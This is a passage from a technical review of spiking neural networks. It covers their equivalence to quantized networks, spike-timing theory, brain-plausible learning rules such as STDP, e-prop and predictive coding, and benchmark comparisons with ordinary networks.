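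Running fifteen steps takes a lot of computation, so the team used fewer steps and gave them different place values. Each spike can be positive or negative, so three steps worth 1, 2 and 4 can represent any whole number from −7 to 7. The usual 4-bit range also includes −8, but the team's scaling never produces that value, so nothing is lost by leaving it out. In the main setting, the parts of the input that come from text get four steps, equivalent to 5-bit precision, and the parts that come from images get three, equivalent to 4-bit precision.

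*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two stages, rounding and then unrolling, to text models such as Meta's Llama 2, without training a spiking network. Much of the work is on reducing the number of spikes. If the rounding maps activations between −1 and 1 onto counts from 0 to 15, an activation of zero gets a count of 7 or 8, so the unit spikes about half the time. Mapping the range symmetrically around zero, with spikes of either sign, gives that unit a count of zero and halves the number of steps. *SpikingBrain* (2025), a report on another family of large spiking models, compares ways to encode a count of 256. Plain spikes take 256 steps, signed spikes take 128 and place values take 8, although eight binary places reach only 255.

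In the extreme case, the encoding does not use time at all. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a network that sends all 32 bits of a standard computer number at once, each on its own channel. The encoding loses no information, and a "spike" is just a bit.

These models keep some of the biological analogy. Signals are all-or-nothing, silent units require little computation, and additions replace multiplications. But the unrolled units have no leak and carry no voltage over from one input to the next, and their threshold acts as a rounding rule. Where every step has equal value, the order of the fifteen steps doesn't affect the result, and Xu, Qin and colleagues note that hardware can run the steps in parallel.

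When the unrolling is exact, each unit in the spiking network carries the same number as the corresponding unit in the quantized network, so a description that fits one unit fits the other equally well. Using spikes therefore doesn't make the network more interpretable, and its spike counts can't match brain recordings better than the quantized network's activations do. Any advantage has to come from hardware that handles sparse additions more efficiently than multiplications.

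### What spike timing can express

The equivalence covers units whose output is a count, but spike timing can carry more information than a count. Besides the equality test described earlier, Maass analysed a function that checks whether two lists of n bits both have a 1 in the same position. One spiking neuron can compute this if the two connections for each position have the same delay and different positions have different delays. Two spikes from the same position then arrive together, while spikes from different positions arrive at different times. With the threshold set at one and a half times the height of a pulse, only a matching pair makes the neuron fire, and small timing errors do not change the result.

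A network of threshold units that outputs yes or no needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) units to do the same job, or 101 units when n is 1,000. When the second list is fixed, the network computes a function of the first list, and each of the 2^n possible second lists requires a different function. Maass shows that each threshold unit multiplies the number of available functions by at most n + 1, so s units provide at most (n + 1)^s functions. This number must be at least 2^n, which gives the bound.

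These bounds apply to feedforward networks, which receive all the bits at once and use each unit once. The spiking neuron's delays spread the pairs over n different moments, so it uses fewer units but takes more time. An ordinary threshold unit that received one pair at each moment could also check whether both bits were 1, and would need only one more unit to store the answer. Using fewer units and more time can still be worthwhile, but the advantage comes from computing over time, which an ordinary recurrent network can also do.

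The shape of the pulse also matters. Maass proved that neurons with rectangular pulses cannot decide whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃ when spike times encode the three numbers, however many neurons the network has, although three threshold units can. Neurons whose pulses rise gradually do not have this limit, because their firing times can shift smoothly. Suppose two incoming spikes each start a ramp that climbs by 0.5 per millisecond, and the neuron's threshold is 2. If the spikes arrive at 2 and 4 milliseconds, the neuron fires at 5 milliseconds, when the ramps have reached 1.5 and 0.5. If the later spike arrives a millisecond sooner, the neuron fires half a millisecond sooner. Its firing time is a weighted sum of its input times, and because a weighted sum is also the basic operation of an ordinary unit, a spiking network can simulate an ordinary one. Maass's *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons*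 showed that the simulation works even when the neurons are noisy. In most networks that run in time steps, a spike makes the voltage jump at once, so there is no ramp to use.

Two papers from 2025 extended the theory to leaky units. Biccari (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks*, proves that a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired by encoding values in spike times. The spikes are only partly responsible for this result, because the last layer of neurons does not reset, and the final readout passes its voltages through an ordinary nonlinear function before adding them up. Ordinary networks can already approximate any such function with sums of this kind.

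Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks*, treat a network as a function from input spike trains to an output spike train. They consider functions that never use future spikes, respond only at the moment of an input spike, and depend on the order of spikes but not the time between them. For several inputs, they also require the output to depend only on the last m moments at which a spike arrived. A spiking network can compute any such function exactly by storing the recent spikes in a small memory circuit and then combining them with logical operations.

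One of its building blocks passes on every second spike. A neuron with a threshold of 1 receives spikes of weight 1 and fires only when its voltage exceeds the threshold. The first spike brings the voltage to exactly 1, so the neuron does not fire. Some of that voltage remains when the next spike arrives, so the total is slightly above 1 and the neuron fires and resets. After a long gap, the remainder is tiny, so unlike Maass's coincidence detector, this building block relies on exact arithmetic that a noisy cell or a low-precision chip could not provide.

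Network size is a greater obstacle. With a single input, a function that depends on m spikes needs a number of neurons proportional to only √m. With several inputs, the number needed in the worst case grows exponentially. Hundrieser and colleagues' lower bound implies that a design able to represent every such function of ten inputs and the last three time steps needs at least 7 million connections. Functions that break down into small steps, each with few inputs or a short memory, need far fewer.

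Like Maass's proofs, the newer theorems show that suitable settings exist, but not that training would find them. Hundrieser and colleagues' construction uses whole-number weights, which they think may be necessary in some cases, whereas training by small adjustments usually produces fractional ones. Ordinary networks have universal approximation theorems too, so having one does not set spiking networks apart. Spiking networks could stand out if they were smaller than ordinary networks on functions that people need, beyond the ones Maass picked.

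### Where the equivalence fails

A leaky spiking unit is still equivalent to a low-precision ordinary one as long as its input is steady. It then fires at equal intervals or not at all, and Biccari gives the interval as τ ln(x/(x − θ)), where τ is the time constant, θ is the threshold, and x is the level the voltage would reach without firing. With a threshold of 1, a time constant of five steps and a window of seven, levels of 1.5, 2 and 3 give one, two and three spikes. The levels at which the spike count rises are unevenly spaced, but an ordinary unit with unevenly spaced rounding levels could produce the same counts.

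When the input varies over time, the leak makes a unit's output depend on when pulses arrive. Two pulses close together can make the unit fire when the same two further apart cannot. An ordinary unit that receives only the pulse count cannot reproduce this difference, because the count is two in both cases.

Loops have a similar effect. A spike that returns to the network at step 3 changes what other units receive at step 4, so the total input to a unit depends on the order of events. Gerstner's *What's Different with Spiking Neurons?* gives three situations in which spikes matter beyond their rate: rapid changes in the input, synchrony between neurons and coincidence detection. Maass's argument from the speed of vision, which Hundrieser and colleagues also make, rules out a slow count of spikes from single cells, but the total number of spikes across a group of cells could still carry the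 value.

The equivalence is also weaker when the input consists of events. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so different time steps contain different information, and adding them up discards the order of events. A still image fed in by direct coding has no such order. Even so, in tests that included event-camera recordings, Shen, Zhao and colleagues found it more effective to use the bit budget for richer spikes and more precise weights than for timing.

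An ordinary network can still match a spiking network that falls outside the simple equivalence. Hundrieser and colleagues show that when spikes fall on a regular grid of time steps, a spiking layer is exactly an ordinary recurrent layer with two hidden units per neuron. One unit has a binary output and supplies the spike, and the other has a clipped graded output and carries the voltage to the next step. If the neurons keep no voltage between steps, the second unit is unnecessary and the network becomes a feedforward one with binary outputs. The fair comparison for sequences and event data is therefore an ordinary network that also has memory, because a low-precision network that processes each input in a single pass would be too weak a baseline.

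## How these networks learn, and how far brain-plausible learning rules get

Theorems about spike timing prove that useful parameter settings exist, but training still has to find them. Backpropagation trains ordinary networks, but in a spiking network it fails at the firing threshold.

### Getting past the threshold

A unit with a threshold of 1 and a voltage of 0.9 outputs 0. If a slightly larger weight raises the voltage to 0.91, the unit still outputs 0, so the slope of the output is zero. The same is true at every voltage except exactly 1, where the output jumps and the slope is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the path from a weight to the error, so a single zero makes the whole product zero and the weight never changes.

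The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network runs with its real threshold, but the backward calculation replaces the threshold's slope with a smooth curve. One common curve is 1/(1 + 10|V − θ|)², where V is the voltage and θ the threshold. With a threshold of 1, it gives 0.25 at a voltage of 0.9 and about 0.03 at 0.5, so learning concentrates on units near the threshold. The voltage also links each time step to the next. If a unit keeps 95% of its voltage per step, an input that arrived 20 steps before an error still receives 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the correction. The backward calculation therefore runs through all the time steps, and the computer must store every unit's activity at each one.

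Gollwitzer and Dietrich (2025) point out in *Random Feature Spiking Neural Networks* that the stand-in slope differs from the network's true slope, which biases the updates in ways that are poorly understood. Their alternative, S-SWIM, needs no gradients. For each hidden neuron, it draws two training examples with similar inputs but very different targets and chooses weights that make the neuron's voltage differ between them. It then finds the last layer's weights by solving a linear least-squares problem. S-SWIM reached high accuracy on time-series forecasting, and gradient training that started from its weights did better in fewer passes through the data.

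Network conversion avoids training through the threshold. Engineers train an ordinary network, copy its weights into a spiking one, and set each spiking unit's threshold to suit the ordinary unit's activations. If a unit's largest activation was 4 and an image gives it an activation of 1, the spiking version fires at about a quarter of the time steps. The large language models with unrolled spike counts come from this kind of procedure, and SpikingBrain's pipeline also starts from an existing model.

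Neither method models how brains learn, though both produce networks that spike. Surrogate-gradient training is backpropagation with a substitute for the spike function's slope, and conversion completes most or all of the learning before the network has any spikes.

### What backpropagation requires

A network with just two weights, of the kind that Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, use as an illustration, is enough to show why neuroscientists doubt that neurons run backpropagation. An input x passes through weight w₁ to a hidden unit, whose activity is h = w₁x, and then through w₂ to the output, w₂h. Let x and the target both be 1 and both weights 0.5. The hidden activity is then 0.5, the output 0.25 and the error 0.75. Backpropagation changes the weights in proportion to

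Δw₂ ∝ error × h = 0.375

Δw₁ ∝ error × w₂ × x = 0.375.

Neuroscientists think that real neurons lack four things this calculation needs.

- Identical forward and backward weights. The change in w₁ depends on w₂, which is the strength of a different synapse. The error would have to return along a second pathway whose strengths exactly match the forward ones. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.
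- Separate phases. The network computes its output, then sends errors back, and only then changes its weights.
- Stored activity. The values of x and h must still be available when the error arrives. In a network that runs over time, so must the values from every earlier step.
- A global error signal. One error, computed at the output, steers every weight. It travels back as positive and negative numbers that change weights without affecting the neurons' activity, which is unlike any known feedback in the brain.

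Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, note that image networks usually rely on convolution, in which many units share identical weights. There is no evidence that neurons coordinate their synapses this way.

### Learning without an error signal

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, is among the best-documented forms of synaptic change in mammals. It strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens it when the order is reversed:

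Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending cell fires first

Δw = −A e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving cell fires first.

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) uses A = 0.003 and τ = 20 ms, so a gap of 10 ms raises or lowers the weight by 0.0018. STDP is a timed form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The Dragon Hatchling, a language model, applies Hebbian updates while it processes text.

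STDP needs only the times of two spikes, so none of the four difficulties arises. But it has no signal for whether a change improved the network's answers, so designers usually add a classifier that learns by another method. Leutenegger trained three convolutional layers with STDP and the layers after them with backpropagation.

Similarity matching also does without an error. Its goal is that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta (2026), in *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching*, state this as a sum over all pairs of inputs, which would normally require storing the whole dataset. They then rearrange the problem so that the network can process one input at a time, with the rule

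ΔW = η(y xᵀ − W),

where x and y are the activities on the two sides of the connections and η is the step size. Each weight moves towards the product of the two activities it connects. A weight of 0.2 between activities of 1 and 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, rises to 0.23. Two extra neurons keep the total activity within limits, and their connections also learn by Hebbian rules. On patches of colour photographs, the units became edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex. With a separately trained classifier, the features did about as well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as those from k-means, a simple clustering method. That is a modest standard.

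### Sending the error by another route

Feedback alignment keeps the error but replaces the backward weights with fixed random ones. In the two-weight network, a random number b takes the place of w₂:

Δw₁ ∝ error × b × x.

The network can still learn when b has the wrong sign, because the forward weights can adapt to it. If b is −0.8, small repeated updates push w₁ below zero, which makes the hidden activity negative. The change in w₂, error × h, is then negative too, so w₂ falls until it has the same sign as b. From there the updates reduce the error, and the weights end near −1.46 and −0.68, whose product is 1. The error rises from 0.75 to about 1.26 before it falls to zero. Feedback alignment removes the need for identical forward and feedback weights, but it still sends a signed error along a separate pathway, in a separate phase, to synapses that have kept a record of their activity.

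Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues designed e-prop, published in 2020, for recurrent spiking networks. The rule splits each update into two factors and adds up their product over time:

Δw ∝ sum over time steps of (learning signal × eligibility trace).

In e-prop, the eligibility trace is a fading record, kept at the synapse, of recent input spikes, weighted by how close the receiving neuron was to its threshold. The learning signal is the current output error, sent directly to each neuron. Each synapse updates its trace as the network runs, so e-prop needs no stored history or backward phase, and sending the error through random feedback connections avoids the weight transport problem. The method still requires a signed error that reaches every neuron, and unlike backpropagation through time, it ignores how a spike changes the later error through other neurons. Bellec and colleagues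 reported that e-prop nonetheless approached the performance of backpropagation through time.

### Letting the network settle

Equilibrium propagation applies to networks whose activity settles into a stable state that minimises a quantity called the energy. The network settles once on its own. A small force of strength β then pulls the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. For networks whose connections have the same strength in both directions, the update is

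Δw ∝ (1/β) × [(product of the two activities when nudged) − (product when free)].

Suppose two connected units have activities of 0.50 and 0.40 when free, and 0.52 and 0.41 under a nudge of 0.1. The product of their activities rises from 0.2000 to 0.2132, and dividing the difference by the nudge gives an update proportional to 0.132. As the nudge shrinks, the update approaches backpropagation's gradient. The error travels as an ordinary change in activity, so it needs no special pathway. But connections must have the same strength in both directions, and each synapse has to compare two settled states, so the network still needs separate phases and a way to store information between them.

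In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and only the difference between prediction and activity drives learning. For the two-weight network, the energy is

½(h − w₁x)² + ½(target − w₂h)².

With the weights held fixed, the hidden activity shifts from 0.5 to 0.8, where the energy is lowest. This leaves a prediction error of 0.3 at the hidden unit and 0.6 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the local prediction error times its input activity. This product is 0.3 for w₁ and 0.48 for w₂, compared with 0.375 for both under backpropagation. All the signals needed for the update are available at the synapse, and no error has to cross the whole network in one sweep. But the activity has to settle before the weights change. In the standard version, the feedback to the hidden unit also depends on w₂, so the weight transport problem still arises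 during settling. Some variants avoid this by learning separate feedback connections.

In Seely and Gould's variant, PC-ALM, each layer accumulates its prediction errors in an extra variable. In this example, the hidden activity returns to 0.5 and the extra variable reaches 0.375, exactly the value backpropagation gives. They prove that linear networks with stable settings always match backpropagation in this way.

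### How far the rules scale

In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues ran the first hard test of these ideas. They argued that people learn many tasks for which evolution did not prepare them, so a rule that cannot learn hard tasks is an unlikely account of the brain. They tested feedback alignment and target propagation, which uses learned approximate inverses of the upper layers to set a target activity for each lower layer. The networks had no shared weights, and the training settings were tuned separately for each method. Some variants came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, but every variant failed badly on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet.

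*Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (2018) tested sign symmetry, in which each backward weight has the same sign as its forward partner but can differ in size. Networks trained this way performed nearly as well on ImageNet as networks trained with backpropagation. The rule still needs some way to keep the signs matched.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) report the strongest result for predictive coding in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They kept the predictive coding energy and used equilibrium propagation's nudges to train a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet, a scale neither method had reached before. The table compares each rule's test accuracy with backpropagation's on the same kind of network.

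| Study | Dataset | Rule | Accuracy (%) | Backpropagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues | ImageNet | Target propagation, best version | 1.7 | 28.6 |
| Bartunov and colleagues | ImageNet | Feedback alignment | 6.9 | 28.6 |
| Kerjan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Predictive coding with nudges | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Kerjan and colleagues | ImageNet | Predictive coding with nudges | 66.2 | 67.7 |
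| Leutenegger | CIFAR-10 | Feedback alignment | 38.8 | 75.0 |
| Leutenegger | CIFAR-10 | Predictive coding | 56.7 | 75.0 |
| Leutenegger | CIFAR-10 | STDP | 57.4 | 75.0 |

Leutenegger ran each rule once, on only 8,000 training images, and used backpropagation to train the final layers of the STDP and predictive coding networks. The comparison did not include a network with random convolutional layers and trained final layers, so the scores do not show how much the local rules contributed.

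Kerjan and colleagues came within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation, but their method's updates approach backpropagation's gradient as the nudges shrink. The network uses convolution, and its settling phase uses the forward weights in reverse. Earlier predictive coding work clamped the output to a mix of the network's own answer and the correct one. On smaller images, this matched nudging on CIFAR-100 but fell well behind on a reduced version of ImageNet, so tests on easy datasets can hide differences that matter at scale.

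Predictive coding networks are also hard to train when they are deep, because their forward signals vanish or explode and settling takes longer. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) addressed the signal problem by multiplying each hidden layer's contribution by 1/√(width × depth), or 1/256 for 512 units and 128 layers. Networks with 128 layers then learned reliably, reaching about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits after five passes through the data and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Much shallower networks can do as well on both datasets, so the experiment shows that the rule can train deep networks, but not that the extra layers improve accuracy.

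Innocenti and colleagues proved for linear networks that predictive coding with this scaling computes the same gradients as backpropagation when the layers are much wider than the network is deep. In their experiments, the gradients matched at the start of training when the width was around 32 times the depth, but in large networks they diverged as training went on. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) notes that the brain is also much wider than it is deep, with 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and six cortical layers. That comparison is suggestive, but the theorems cover only linear networks. PC-ALM doesn't need the extra width. With settling steps equal to twice the depth, it matched backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST in networks of up to 128 layers, including narrow ones where standard predictive coding did poorly. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet,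 a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it beat standard predictive coding but stayed below backpropagation.

Hebbian rules lag further behind. The network in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) scored 5.7 percentage points below a convolutional network with the same number of parameters on CIFAR-10, and 7.5 points below it on CIFAR-100. Local plasticity improved the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 18.7 points over its fixed filters alone. Letting gradients cross between layers added another 3.3 points, which is the accuracy lost to strict locality in this design. The sparse rule in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) performed about 3.7% worse than backpropagation with the same hidden layer.

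*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) is an apparent exception. It uses a local Hebbian rule to train a network in which each neuron's synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. The network reached 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 35.6% and 37.1% for two ordinary convolutional networks of similar size. But its units come in pairs with "on" and "off" responses, so the gain may come from the architecture. It also used symmetric bottom-up and top-down connections. Earlier predictive coding work, with a different network, had reached 55.3% on this dataset.

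So far, the rules that scale best are those that come closest to computing backpropagation's gradient. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no strictly local rule had matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model with comparable compute. It counts a rule as strictly local only if the rule sends no backpropagation-style errors through the network, even over random connections. Looser forms of local learning have since been applied to larger models, and *SOLO* (2026) uses one to pretrain language models with a billion or more parameters.

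### Evidence from animals

The most direct evidence for STDP comes from experiments on single synapses. In 1998, Guoqiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo paired spikes in cultured rat hippocampal neurons and found that the order and spacing of the spikes determined whether a synapse grew stronger or weaker. This shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it accounts for learning a skill, which seems to require some information about whether attempts succeed.

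In an experiment first reported in 2023 by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues, mice learned to rotate a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two small groups of cortical neurons that had different effects on it. Signals in the neurons' outer dendrites carried information about reward and error, and their sign depended on a neuron's role in the task. Disrupting these signals impaired learning. A single reward signal broadcast equally to all cells would not differ in sign between neurons, so the result favours rules that deliver a separate teaching signal to each neuron. Backpropagation, feedback alignment, e-prop and predictive coding all do this, so the result does not favour backpropagation over the others.

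Evidence for predictive coding comes mostly from neural activity. In a 2017 study, Caspar Schwiedrzik and Winrich Freiwald taught macaques pairs of faces that followed one another, then changed the first face so that the second was unexpected. A lower visual area that is sensitive to the angle of a face responded only briefly to unexpected angles, but its response to an unexpected person persisted. Since higher areas represent identity, this suggests that their predictions reach the lower area. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) reports the same pattern in a predictive network after further training on face sequences. Neither result shows that prediction errors change synapses.

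In predictive coding, activity settles into a pattern that fits the correct answer before any weight changes. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues (2024) call this prospective configuration. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If an injured ear keeps the bear from hearing the water, backpropagation weakens a shared connection, which also lowers the expectation of salmon. Prospective configuration adjusts other weights to protect the expectation of salmon. They reported that the principle reproduces patterns from several learning experiments with people and rats. Seely and Gould note that PC-ALM loses this property when it converges on backpropagation's gradients. Adding a leak to the extra variable recovers much of the property but somewhat reduces agreement with backpropagation.

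Defenders of backpropagation reply that the brain need not run the algorithm exactly. Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in a 2020 review that feedback connections could change neurons' activity, and that the resulting differences could serve as local error signals. Equilibrium propagation and target propagation are working examples. With feedback alignment, networks can learn even when feedback weights don't exactly match forward weights, at least on small tasks. Allowing approximations makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because many different rules qualify. The animal experiments rule out the simplest alternatives, but they have not identified one rule.

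### Whether local rules give more brain-like or readable networks

Leutenegger (2026) tested whether a network and the human visual cortex treat the same pairs of images as similar, using brain scans of three people who viewed 720 images. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* first reported that predictive coding and STDP preserved far more similarity to the primary visual cortex than backpropagation did, but a correction in August 2026 withdrew this claim. A software error had left some layers of the predictive coding and STDP networks in training mode during the test, which hid the changes being measured. With the error fixed, training lowered the similarity score by 0.040 with predictive coding, 0.031 with backpropagation and 0.018 with STDP.

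Even the corrected ranking is weak evidence about the learning rules themselves. The predictive coding filters had barely changed during training, and in a later analysis, standardising the units' activity reversed the drop for backpropagation. In a brain area that responds to objects, networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all resembled the brain more than an untrained network did, with no detectable difference among the three.

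Gütlin and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training one architecture in several ways. Their main version blocks gradients between levels but uses ordinary gradients within each level, so its learning is local to a level but not to a single synapse. It matched human brain scans significantly better than two standard image networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse. The two versions that let gradients cross between levels did significantly better in 16 of 28 such comparisons and significantly worse in two. Local learning therefore did about as well as full backpropagation, but not clearly better.

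The local version's top-down pathway did explain more of the brain's activity beyond what the bottom-up pathway explained, in three groups of visual areas. That measure also rises if the bottom-up pathway explains less, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the network is more brain-like. Two versions closer to classic predictive coding, which subtract the prediction from the input, did worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons.

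None of these comparisons measured interpretability. Gollwitzer and Dietrich call S-SWIM interpretable, and people can trace each hidden neuron's weights to the pair of examples that produced them. A test of interpretability would have to show that knowing these pairs helps people predict what the network does. Sridharan and colleagues obtained easily recognisable edge detectors, but these lost their shape as activity became denser. To tell whether the learning rule or the sparse activity produced them, a matched control would need to train the same network by backpropagation with equally sparse activity.

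## Accuracy, memory over time and robustness against ordinary networks

The highest-scoring spiking networks are trained with surrogate gradients or converted from ordinary networks, because strictly local learning rules still fall short on hard tasks. Their scores measure only whether spiking networks are useful.

Published scores are a poor guide even to usefulness, because each team picks its own training schedule and some teams start from networks already trained on other data. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, retrained eight spiking transformers under one protocol. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts its input into pieces, such as patches of an image, and passes information between them through an operation called attention. On CIFAR-10, the eight models scored between 94.98% and 96.24%. One of them, SpikingResformer, had a published score of 97.40%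 starting from pretrained weights, but reached 95.69% when trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, its score fell from 85.98% to 79.45%.

The protocol used the same settings for every model and a single random seed, so it may understate the accuracy of some designs and cannot rank models a few tenths of a point apart. The choice of neuron made about as much difference as the choice of architecture. Letting the network adjust the neurons' leak during training raised Spikformer's accuracy from 95.12% to 96.06%. Shen and colleagues describe such gains as consistent, but the Spike-driven Transformer gained only 0.14 points from the same change and did worse with three other neuron types.

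### The cost of spike codes

These accuracies all depend on direct coding, which feeds the image in as graded numbers. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with true spike codes, Spikformer's accuracy fell from 95.12% to 82.83% with a rate code, 82.75% with a phase code and 82.10% with a time-to-first-spike code. Two other models lost between 9 and 12 points.

They attribute the loss to the sparser input and to attention that treats each time step separately and so cannot combine evidence across steps. The codes also discard much of the image. With four time steps, the phase code sends only the top four of a pixel's eight bits, which leaves 16 brightness levels out of 256. The first-spike code has four possible arrival times. The rate code draws its spikes at random, so a mid-grey pixel has only a three-in-eight chance of firing at exactly two of the four steps. The benchmark does not include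 an ordinary network trained on equally coarse images, which would show how much of the loss comes from the missing detail.

### Where the work is done

In attention, each patch of the image produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of that patch's value it receives. In the spiking version, the lists contain only 0s and 1s, and the match is the number of positions where both the query and the key have a 1. For example, a query of 1011 and a key of 1110 have a match of 2.

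To find out how much this matching contributes, Shen and colleagues fixed the weights that produce queries and keys at random values and trained the rest of the network. Separately, they thinned out the front end, four convolutional layers that process the image before attention. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. SEMM is an addition to Spikformer that chooses among several attention modules.

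| Model | Original | Random attention | Two front-end layers | One front-end layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | 95.12 | 94.96 | 91.92 | 78.21 |
| Spike-driven Transformer | 95.77 | 95.45 | 94.03 | 77.34 |
| Spikformer with SEMM | 94.98 | 95.57 | 93.33 | 89.24 |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 90.89 | 88.46 | – | – |

Random attention lowered the spiking models' accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and one model improved. Cutting the front end to one layer lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points. On these small photographs, most of the accuracy evidently comes from convolution, a technique that ordinary image networks have used for decades, and learned spiking attention adds little.

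The comparison with the ordinary transformer, which lost 2.4 points, is limited because that model apparently had no convolutional front end and so had to rely more on attention. An ordinary transformer with the same four layers might have lost just as little. Random attention still passes information between patches, because the values remain trainable.

Shen and colleagues then tried a stronger form of spiking attention that contains its own convolutions. With a one-layer front end, it raised Spikformer's accuracy to 89.97% and the Spike-driven Transformer's to 87.33%, while the SEMM model's dropped to 84.95%.

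*Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary transformer with spiking ones that have the same 9.32 million parameters. The ordinary transformer scored 96.73% on CIFAR-10 and 81.02% on CIFAR-100, while a spiking version with leaky units scored 95.95% and 80.37%. This is a closer match than the comparison with the ordinary transformer that scored 90.89%, which could also give the impression that spikes improve accuracy.

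The paper's own adaptive unit narrowed the first gap, scoring 96.27%, and closed the second, scoring 81.11%. Its lead of 0.09 points on CIFAR-100 means little, because the paper reports both 80.37% and 80.22% for what appears to be the same leaky baseline, a larger difference than the lead. The adaptive unit is very close to an ordinary low-precision one. It rounds its voltage to one of five neighbouring whole numbers, and each layer learns where that range sits. In the main setting, it does this once per image, so it carries no voltage forward.

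There are fewer comparisons with ordinary networks on larger tasks. Shen and colleagues trained a spiking network to find objects in photographs, and it scored 1.7 out of 100 when trained from scratch and 10.5 when it started from pretrained weights. They trained it for only ten passes through the data and did not compare it with an ordinary detector.

### Memory over time

Classifying a still image doesn't require a spiking unit to remember anything, so any natural advantage should appear when the input unfolds over time. A common test presents an image as a sequence of pixels. Sequential MNIST uses the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, a harder version shuffles them in one fixed order, and sequential CIFAR uses colour photographs. Shen and colleagues list the following accuracies, in per cent.

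| Network | Spiking? | Digits | Shuffled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPConv, a convolutional network | No | 99.75 | 99.10 | 84.86 |
| Vision transformer | No | 98.00 | 97.73 | 74.95 |
| Vision transformer with convolutional front end | No | 99.19 | 98.19 | 85.62 |
| SpikingSSM | Yes | 99.60 | 98.40 | – |
| Spikformer | Yes | 98.84 | 97.97 | 84.26 |
| Spikformer with SEMM | Yes | 99.33 | 98.46 | 85.61 |

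Shen and colleagues conclude that spiking transformers lag behind ordinary networks on these tasks, but their results are more mixed. Spikformer with SEMM beats the ordinary transformer with a convolutional front end on both digit tests and nearly ties with it on photographs, although SMPConv does best on digits. The front end again matters far more than the spikes, since adding it raises the ordinary transformer's score on photographs by almost 11 points.

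These results show little about memory in spiking units, because the spiking transformers take in the whole line of pixels at once and repeat it for four time steps. Their voltages therefore do not carry information from early pixels to late ones.

SpikingSSM does read the pixels one at a time. It belongs to a family that adds spikes to state space models, the non-spiking sequence networks that also inspired SiLIF. A state space model keeps a list of numbers, the state, and updates it at each step:

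new state = A × old state + B × input.

The simplest case is a leaky unit that never fires. Its state is one number, the voltage, and A is the share of the voltage it keeps at each step. After 784 steps, practically nothing of the first pixel remains if A is 0.95, but about 46% remains if A is 0.999. A model with some states that decay very slowly can therefore retain information from the whole line.

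Spikes slow training because each reset changes the voltage at the next step, so a computer can't calculate all the steps in parallel. According to *NEURONSPARK* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), SpikingSSM avoids this with a small auxiliary network that predicts all the spikes at once. SpikingSSM has the best spiking score on plain digits, 0.15 points below SMPConv, and scores 0.7 points below SMPConv on shuffled digits. Its long memory comes from the state space recurrence, which ordinary networks can use without spikes.

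Event cameras seem better suited to spikes, but the evidence is thinner. The usual test, CIFAR10-DVS, consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 photographs moving on a screen. In the published results that Shen and colleagues collected, spiking transformers trained directly on it score between 78.9% and 84.0%. A model converted from an ordinary network reaches 88.1%, and one that uses transfer learning reaches 89.8%. The collection includes no ordinary network, so we can't tell from it whether spikes help. The task is also a weak test of timing, because every photograph moves in the same kind of way and a network can recognise a shape from the summed events.

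Speech is a better test because the order of sounds matters. In 2020, Benjamin Cramer, Friedemann Zenke and colleagues released recordings of spoken digits and command words that a model of the inner ear had turned into spikes. In their first comparison, ordinary convolutional and recurrent networks beat the spiking networks. Later spiking networks, including some that learn how long each signal should take to arrive, scored higher than those ordinary networks. This is progress, but a fair comparison would use a recent ordinary sequence model of the same size, tuned just as carefully.

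### Language models built from ordinary ones

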